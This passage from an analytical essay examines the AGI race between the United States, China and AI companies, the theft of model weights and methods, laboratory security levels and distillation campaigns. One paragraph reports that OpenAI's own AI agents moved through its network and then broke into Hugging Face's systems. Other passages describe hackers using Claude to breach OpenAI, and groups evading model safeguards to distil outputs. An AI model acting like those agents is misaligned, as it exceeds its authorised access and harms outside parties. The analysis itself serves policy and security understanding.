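The race also depends on what a state learns about its rival. Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of a rival's capability, while *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers whether a company can see that its rival has stopped. If each company can see this at once, neither continues past a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. The two kinds of knowledge can be hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who checks whether a project has stopped may also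 learn how far it has got.

### Where companies differ from states

Companies can face the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh recall that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in RAND's, a company facing a low risk keeps going regardless of what its rival does, while one facing a high risk wants to stop only if its rival stops. If the companies have too little trust in each other's willingness to stop, every outcome in the model is a disaster.

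*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Once the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan adds that a company that thinks it is safer than its rivals has another reason to go first. In the earlier example with *D* at 100, suppose a company believes it has an 80% chance of deploying AGI safely and its rival has only a 60% chance. Going first is then better by 34 instead of 14, and the difference grows with *D*. The companies most worried about a catastrophe may therefore be among the most eager to race, and Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.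 A government that distrusts its rival's safety standards could reason the same way.

Companies differ from states mainly in having a government above them. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between sovereign states. A government can set safety rules for all its companies at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic competitor by obeying them. It could also make a company put up money that it would forfeit by deploying AGI without a safety certificate, but nobody could impose such a penalty on the United States or China. Tan calculates that the sum would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to remove the suicide region. No company could pay that for a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still discourage haste.

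The payoffs differ too. A company that comes second may lose customers or go bankrupt, while a state may fear losing its independence. But much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company, so *c* may be smaller for its managers than for the country as a whole. Companies may therefore be willing to take the same risk for a smaller prize than governments would.

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go. A government that wanted to go slowly would have to restrain its own companies, which could object that their foreign competitors face no such restraint. Rivalry between states therefore makes domestic rules harder to pass, even though those rules are the best way to slow a race between companies.

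## Do governments and AI companies act on the expectation?

In the game models, every government thinks coming first is worth far more than coming second, but real governments may not. Talk of a race is weak evidence that they do, because a president who wants data centres built and a company that wants lighter rules both have reason to talk that way, whatever they think of AGI. Choices that require a government to give something up are better evidence. A government that expected AGI to bring permanent dominance would put developing it ahead of profitable uses of today's AI, keep its best models at home and treat a rival's project as a threat to its survival. A government engaged in ordinary competition would want its companies to sell as much AI as they could, including to foreigners.

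### Rehearsing the decision

Nobody has yet had to respond to a rival's AGI, so researchers ask people to act out the decision. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first published report on these exercises, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

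The participants advise the American president, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. First, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is about five times what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Then a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

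Participants' advice depended on how valuable they thought it was to reach AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants' views of the advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

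Belief and action were linked as the theory predicts, but the exercise cannot show which came first. Someone who already distrusts China may both expect AGI to be decisive and favour confrontation. The scenario also assumed that China had a crash programme, though whether it really has one is disputed. The participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage, which suggests that many were unsure. Girven, also of RAND, calls the exercises a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AGI, but the participants faced no consequences for a bad decision.

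In an older game, Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), its developers found that teams playing governments sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI when they think they are falling behind. The developers built the game to simulate a race, so it is better evidence of how a race might go wrong than of whether governments would enter one.

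### What Washington has done

In January 2025 the United States had no national programme named for AGI, and the Biden administration had preferred pilot programmes to moonshots, according to a memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank (SCSP, 2025). Yet Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out.

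Transformer also links the chip export controls of October 2022 to a few advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and later became head of RAND. But the controls came a month before ChatGPT, and keeping advanced chips from China's armed forces would have been reason enough to impose them.

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which is less than a decisive strategic advantage. The plan compares this race to the space race, which the United States won without gaining the ability to disarm the Soviet Union.

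Most of the measures in the plan are consistent with ordinary competition. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* finds that the section on innovation is based on the idea that American advantage will come from startups, workers, manufacturers and federal agencies as well as from the strongest models. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Successful challenges could help companies reach AGI sooner, but could equally help them sell products such as customer-service software.

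RAND researchers divide the competition into five races. Countries compete to develop AGI, spread AI through their economies, dominate the world's AI ecosystem and put AI to military use, and they also need to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that the benefits of AGI would come over time rather than all at once, and that accidents would reduce them. A country that reached AGI later could therefore overtake the first by coping better with accidents. A government that accepted this view would have much less reason to panic when a rival came close to AGI.

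American policy moved somewhat closer to treating AGI as a single prize in 2026. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Any army might do this with a useful technology. In June Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

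On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The action against Anthropic is the strongest sign that American officials see leading models as strategic assets. Export controls are meant to keep models from foreigners, and the government was willing to hurt a leading American company to enforce one. But officials may have been worried about misuse, such as cyberattacks. The models were also back after 19 days, so the action does not look like an attempt to keep them from China permanently. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information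 about its testing framework, so outsiders have to guess at its reasoning.

Trump announced an "AI Force" on 19 September. He rejected any slowdown and called the fear that superintelligence might threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). Graham (2026) reports in *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* that Trump compared the proposed force to the Space Force but offered few details about its mission, authority or place in government.

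On 29 September, the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), alongside an accord with the industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 4 October, Trump formally announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He said it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in a technology which "many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

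Those technologies took decades to spread, so the comparisons are closer to Ding's view of AI than to Bostrom's. The name of the force is even weaker evidence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so officials who now write about superintelligence may mean ordinary AI software.

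Trump's refusal to slow down is better evidence, because it fits a government that values winning and thinks the danger is small. In RAND's game model, such a government accelerates AI development no matter what its rival does. It only has to think the prize is worth more than the risk, even if it doesn't think the prize is decisive.

Trump has kept talking to China, however. He and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was also on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September. A president who expected to be able to dictate terms to China within a few years would have less to gain from such talks, though he might still want them to keep Beijing calm.

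### What Beijing has done

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many sectors, rather than AGI. The 2017 national plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research, education and government services. Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

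Some Chinese organisations do pursue AGI openly. SCSP counts at least two national programmes. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence focuses on fundamental research and training researchers, while the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence draws on cognitive science and neuroscience to build AGI that people can control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, tried four ways of interpreting the evidence and concluded that China's approach is a messy mixture of all four. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

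The Chinese state is paying for some work on AGI at research institutes. This work falls far short of the crash programme in RAND's scenario, but the state could expand it.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 of its own AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

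Beijing loses nothing by exempting technology that is already public, because nobody can take it back. The simplified licensing is more revealing, since it would make it easier for Chinese companies to keep giving away new models. A government that expected those models to decide the balance of power would want to keep them to itself. The draft looks more like an attempt to protect some valuable technology while Chinese companies win users abroad. It would also let Beijing stop the giveaways later.

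China is also competing for influence over other countries' AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents a September statement by G20 ministers as the start of an American response, although China's representatives joined in issuing it. This rivalry is over standards and markets, where a country that comes second still gains something.

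China's military writers may see more at stake than its economic planners do. Research by Xiao, which Patell and Guest quote, describes some who read AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although DeepMind had no public agreement with the Pentagon. Now that eight AI companies have agreed to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks, Chinese analysts have better grounds for linking American AI companies to the state. This suggests that they would treat an American company's breakthrough as the American government's, though it doesn't prove that they expect a decisive prize.

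### An American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the race to AGI is largely an American story. An essay in The Wire China also calls it a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" that American technologists and policymakers have spread since the release of ChatGPT. The differences between American and Chinese policies support this view. So does the fact that American companies benefit from the story, because a government that fears losing to China is less likely to restrain them. Experts on a Federation of American Scientists (2026) panel were more cautious, saying that American strategy has to take China into account but warning against thinking of the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

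One reply is that pursuing adoption does not rule out pursuing AGI. Companies that sell today's AI can spend the revenue on building better models, and a country short of chips has good reason to talk about adoption whatever its longer-term aims. It would also have reason to hide a serious AGI programme from a rival that might sabotage it. But this last argument treats a lack of evidence for a programme as evidence of a hidden one, so someone who accepts it could never learn that China was not racing.

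A better reply is that China's present priorities are a poor guide to what it would do if the United States seemed close to building AGI. The theory can hold even if Beijing is not racing now, provided that Beijing reacts once it sees AGI coming and believes the United States would gain a great deal from it. American conduct may help create that belief. A Chinese official can read that the American president wants dominance and has founded a force named after superintelligence. Even an official who doubts Silicon Valley's forecasts could conclude that Washington might believe them.

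A government might try to steal or pre-empt AGI without believing that it is a decisive prize, as CNAS's recommendations show. CNAS holds that AGI would not automatically bring the United States or China geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to find valuable tasks for it and make it cheaper than the alternatives, which might not always be feasible. Yet CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first, and to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it. Evidence of spying or contingency planning therefore cannot show that a government believes in a decisive prize, because a large but ordinary advantage is reason enough for either.

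### Companies that warn and race

The leading AI companies are more open about wanting AGI than either government, and The Wire China notes that they are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it. Investors might pay that much for a very profitable product, so the spending alone is not evidence of how the companies expect AGI to affect the balance of power. It is harder to explain why companies that describe the technology as extremely dangerous hurry to build it anyway. Similarly, players who ran companies in Intelligence Rising stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.

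Critics say that Anthropic does something close to this. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so signing does not imply agreement on what Anthropic should do instead.

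Twelve days after the statement, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

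Six weeks is nearly half of the best open-weight model's lag in early December, but smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If they are right, Anthropic is giving up very little of its lead, and the delay is weak evidence that it would put safety ahead of winning. The delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic would put winning first, because a company that thought every day might decide the race would not have delayed at all.

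The pause in releases is ambiguous too. A company would hold back its best models if it worried about misuse or if it wanted to keep their benefits from its rivals, and a foreign government would not be able to tell which was the reason.

If Anthropic's leaders believe, as Tan suggests, that AGI would be safer in their hands than in a competitor's, it makes sense that they both warn about AGI and race to build it. By that reasoning, coming first is enormously important, as much for preventing a disaster as for gaining power.

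The 14-day wait goes against the expectation more directly than the training delay does. If AI research by AI widens a lead, each wait holds back the research that would keep Anthropic ahead. Two weeks matter little while competitors are months behind, but they would matter much more if a competitor were about to catch up. Anthropic has so far promised the wait only as an experiment.

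## What a rival could steal and what it would gain

A state that is behind in AI may find it quicker to take the leader's work than to match it. It could target the model weights, the algorithmic insights used to build the model, or the model's outputs, which it could use for distillation.

| Target | What the thief gets | What else it needs | How long it stays valuable | Would the owner notice? |
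|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of one model | Chips to run it and some skilled staff | Usually months, until better models are available | Perhaps, because the file is so large |
| Algorithmic insights | The ability to build better models | Compute, data and skilled engineers | Weeks to years | Often not |
| Outputs | Training data that passes on some of the model's abilities | A model to train, compute and engineers | Months, though the thief can keep collecting | It can see the requests but may not recognise their purpose |

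### Taking the model

Weights can fill terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. Their size helps an owner who limits how fast data can leave the building. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in a little over two days at ten megabytes a second, but would need more than seven months at 100 kilobytes a second, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

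A thief with the weights can run and adapt the model without doing any research of its own. But China has far fewer chips than the United States, so it could not run as many copies.

The value of the theft also depends on what the thief already has. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A copy of the best American model would therefore have saved China's leading developers about seven months. A state with no good models of its own can already download open-weight models that are only about four months behind, which limits what it would gain from theft. Either thief would gain more time by stealing a model that the leader has not released.

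### Taking the methods

A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Someone who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have made each of their own models much more useful, although the theft would not have given them a model to run.

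Knowing which experiments failed is also valuable. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware has other uses, but the difference suggests how much a developer may spend before it knows how to set up the final run. A thief with the leader's research notes could skip many of the earlier experiments.

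A rival that stole a method would still need the compute, data and engineers to use it. A group without these could sell the method to a government that has them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal. Outsiders can infer some insights without spying, from how a model behaves, but other insights leave no visible trace in the finished product.

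A developer may never learn that a rival has stolen one of its methods. Someone can reveal a method in conversation without taking any files, and a rival that starts using the same method may have discovered it independently.

Methods lose their value once others find or publish them. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes how rivals usually work out a leader's important advances eventually, so a method is worth most to a thief when the leader has only just found it.

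Theft, then, mainly saves a rival time. A government that agrees with Ding that adoption matters more than invention could often wait and get the same abilities cheaply, but one that expects a lead of a few months to decide the balance of power would spend far more to get the same secrets.

### How much compute a stolen method replaces

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that steals methods 12 months ahead of its own gains the equivalent of having about 2.8 times as much compute (2^(12/8)). Methods 24 months ahead are equivalent to 8 times as much (2^(24/8)).

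These figures are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, so twelve months of progress in methods could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.5 to 64 times the compute. Newer estimates also disagree. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts algorithmic progress at only about 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about four times a year.

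The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the data are combined. It forecasts a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

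| Estimated gain per year | Value of 7 months of methods | 12 months | 24 months | Months of methods needed to offset a tenfold shortage of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Gundlach) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 59 |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 2.2 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 times (MIRI) | 5.7 | 20 | 400 | 9 |

If Chinese developers' methods trail American ones by as long as their models do, the seven-month column applies. Seven months of progress in methods would not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute on any of these estimates. Chinese developers may also have less to learn than their lag suggests, since they have probably found efficient methods of their own. MIRI's measure is the closest to a follower's situation, but a follower can get some of those savings from published research without stealing anything.

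The leader would also keep advancing after the theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a leader multiplies its training compute by 2.8 in less than eight months just by using more chips.

A thief with few chips may gain even less than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments comparing older and newer designs trained with different amounts of compute. Most of the improvement came from methods that help more as compute increases. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the innovations that help equally at any scale gave less than a tenfold gain in total, which was under 10% of the overall improvement when the researchers extrapolated to 2025. The same stolen document would therefore be more useful to a state with huge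 data centres than to one without. Export controls on chips reduce what a rival can gain from theft as well as what it can build alone.

### Learning from the outputs

A rival can collect a model's outputs by paying for access like any other customer, though developers' terms usually forbid using those outputs to train competing models. The rival learns only what appears in the answers. It also needs a reasonably capable model to train on them, as DeepSeek's smaller models showed.

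The owner handles every request, so it has a better chance of noticing distillation than of noticing secrets leaked in conversation. But it is hard to tell a rival from a customer who asks a lot of questions.

Offering a model to the public may expose sensitive information, including its weights. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract such information. AI developers have had much less time to learn which systems stay secure under constant use than cryptographers, who have had decades of trial and error.

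If a leader keeps its best model for internal use, rivals can't distill it. A rival that wants the model's abilities then has to copy the weights, steal the methods or develop its own, so it has a stronger motive to steal the weights or methods.

### When the model can do research

A stolen model that writes good software helps the thief's economy, but one that can do AI research also helps the thief build the next model. If each model greatly speeds up work on the next, this ability matters far more than anything else the model can do. It would also weaken the usual argument that stolen weights soon become obsolete, because the thief could use them to keep improving its own models.

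A thief would still need compute to keep up with the leader. If AI systems did nearly all the research, a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would progress only about a tenth as fast. The theft would bring it level with the leader, but six months later it would be more than five months behind again. A thief with as many chips as the leader could stay level.

A thief with fewer chips could also catch up again by stealing the next model, so an intruder with lasting access to a laboratory is more dangerous than one who steals a single file.

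A research model may also reveal its owner's methods. Weights can already reveal some of the techniques used to make them, and a model trained on a laboratory's code and internal documents might be able to explain those techniques to whoever runs it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on using sensitive insights as training data among their security measures, and warn that internal AI assistants with broad access might show staff information they aren't permitted to see. As a laboratory hands more of its research to AI, a thief could get more of its know-how by copying one file.

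Models are not yet this valuable. As of August 2026, Claude did none of Anthropic's AI research fully autonomously, so a thief would still need researchers who could choose the model's tasks and check its results.

### What it would take to keep the secrets

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues divide attackers into five levels by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, and set a level of protection against each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attacker levels but adapt the protections to safeguard algorithmic insights.

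| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Main protections for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security, much the same as for weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Good practice throughout the company; only teams that need sensitive research see it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for insiders |
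| 4 | Leading states, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Vetted staff confined to one compartment, isolated facilities, possibly housing on site |

Disloyal employees don't fit neatly into these levels, since they have much less money than a criminal group but already work inside the building. The report's goal for level 5 is only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most attacks. Even level 4 would be hard for a company to reach, because the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations at that level a year.

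The report lists 44 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might obtain insights. They fall into nine categories, including software flaws, stolen login details, people, surveillance, physical entry and suppliers. The 2024 report on weights had already covered 38 of them. Most of the six new ones involve what people might say or what someone might see or overhear.

The twenty experts in the study rated using human sources as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states. An employee may be bribed, or may simply talk too freely at a conference or a party. Knowledge of a company's methods is harder to contain than its model weights, which can be kept on a few servers, because employees carry that knowledge with them outside work.

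The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing the research so that few people or computers hold all of it. A spy recruited in one compartment then learns only what that compartment holds. For example, a method that is useful only when complete might be split among four compartments. An attacker with an independent one-in-two chance of getting into each would have a one-in-sixteen chance of getting the whole method.

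Compartments slow research because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The report describes a hypothetical researcher at level 5 who needs a result from another compartment. She doesn't know who works there, so she can't ask them directly. Instead, an administrator passes on her request, two people prepare a summary without the sensitive details, a security officer reviews it, and someone delivers it in person.

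If such rules made a laboratory 25% slower, it would lose three months of progress a year. That would be nearly half its lead over a rival that was seven months behind and didn't steal, but the delay would be well worth accepting if the rival would otherwise steal everything. A laboratory doesn't know whether its rival would steal, and that may depend on how well the laboratory protects itself.

The experts disagreed about this trade-off more than about the dangers. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought physical measures such as shielded rooms were essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. Only one participant listed expertise in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how secrets leak than about how far protecting them would slow the work.

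Finding suitable staff would be another problem. AI Frontiers cites figures suggesting that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might have trouble passing a government background check. Engineers who dislike the restrictions can also work elsewhere. Nevo replies that most laboratory staff don't need direct access to the weights, so only small groups would have to accept the strictest rules. That is a good argument for weights but a weaker one for methods, which many more people need to know to do their jobs.

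### How well protected are the laboratories now?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the protections in levels 1 and 2, and could probably start on level 3 at once. Levels 4 and 5 would take years and might need government help. Their judgement was about the industry in general and was not based on inspecting any laboratory.

A break-in at OpenAI on 25 July 2026 gives some reason to doubt it. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron, who publish as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), describe the break-in in *Hacking OpenAI*. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they took over several employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach OpenAI's internal code. This took less than 72 hours from their first discovery. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they submitted a harmless proposed change to the code and then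 stopped.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the team's first report and later paid them $6,500. The team had also broken into a forum hosted by another company, but OpenAI's reward programme excluded that forum, so OpenAI stressed that the payment was for the flaw on its own side. The published timeline gives no sign that OpenAI had noticed the intruders before they identified themselves.

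*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the team spent less than $3,000 on AI use, under a third of the budget RAND assigns to a level 2 attacker. That figure excludes the time of three specialists who had been studying AI companies for months, so the whole operation probably falls between levels 2 and 3. It was still tiny compared with what a state could attempt.

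CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents the case as evidence of how vulnerable the leading laboratories are. It is strong evidence that algorithmic insights are vulnerable, since code is one of the main places laboratories keep them, but much weaker evidence about weights, because the team did not report reaching any. Hacktron sells security services and so benefits from a dramatic story, but OpenAI's fix and payment support the main facts.

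The case also suggests that RAND's levels are already out of date. The experts met in May 2025, nearly a year before any model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. An attacker with $10,000 can now do more than those experts had in mind. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, as trusted users of Claude Mythos Preview did. But they have to fix every important flaw, while an intruder may need only one or two.

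Even when an alarm goes off, staff have to recognise what it means. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test. Staff traced it to OpenAI's own AI agents, which were moving through the network, and decided the test could continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A laboratory that misjudges an alarm about its own agents could also misjudge one about an intruder, such as a foreign spy.

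OpenAI (2026) has since set out plans for stronger network protections, regular security tests and better monitoring of its research systems. Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model partly to improve security. Much of the public evidence concerns OpenAI because OpenAI and the people who broke into it published what happened. Other laboratories may be better protected, or they may have had break-ins they have not noticed or disclosed.

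## What is known about theft so far

The best-documented theft of a strategic technology is Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project. Historians can draw on decrypted Soviet cables, confessions and notes from the KGB's archives, yet they still disagree about how much time the theft saved the Soviet Union. There is much less public evidence about thefts from AI companies, and most of it comes from the companies and governments making the accusations.

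### The atomic spies

The two most important spies were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and was already helping Soviet intelligence when he joined the American bomb project. Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, when he was 19. Both passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Soviet scientists copied it for their first bomb. They had reason to expect execution if the test failed, and getting the design from two sources reassured them that it wasn't American disinformation.

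Other spies supplied a tiny sample of uranium-235 and plant designs from Oak Ridge, where the United States enriched uranium. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff, but they handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of uranium. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality ore. With poorer ore, the Soviet Union would have needed a lot of time and money to separate enough uranium-235 for the simplest kind of bomb. The poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb needs the more complicated design that the spies had provided. A stolen method that saved compute could similarly weaken chip export controls.

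The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway estimates that espionage saved two to three years. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Michael Gordin questions whether it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty.

The estimates differ partly because nobody can observe how long the Soviet programme would have taken without spies. Soviet scientists were among the best in the world, and they also had the Smyth Report, a technical history of the American project that the United States released five days after bombing Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Checking a working design takes time, as Gordin says, but it is usually quicker than inventing one, so spying probably saved the Soviets some time.

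Two years may have mattered a great deal. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans.

### The distillation campaigns

In the largest known effort to copy American AI, Chinese companies use distillation, which requires no spies. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* traces the accusations against them to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

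On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee that deals with China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. In passages that The News quotes, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and had sent their requests through third parties to hide the source.

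Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed numbers. Three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About four-fifths | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |
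| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Agents' reasoning and use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

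Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in making the campaigns look important. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own systems.

The White House took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts and tricks to get round models' safeguards. He promised to share intelligence on the campaigns with American AI companies. In July he accused Moonshot by name of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

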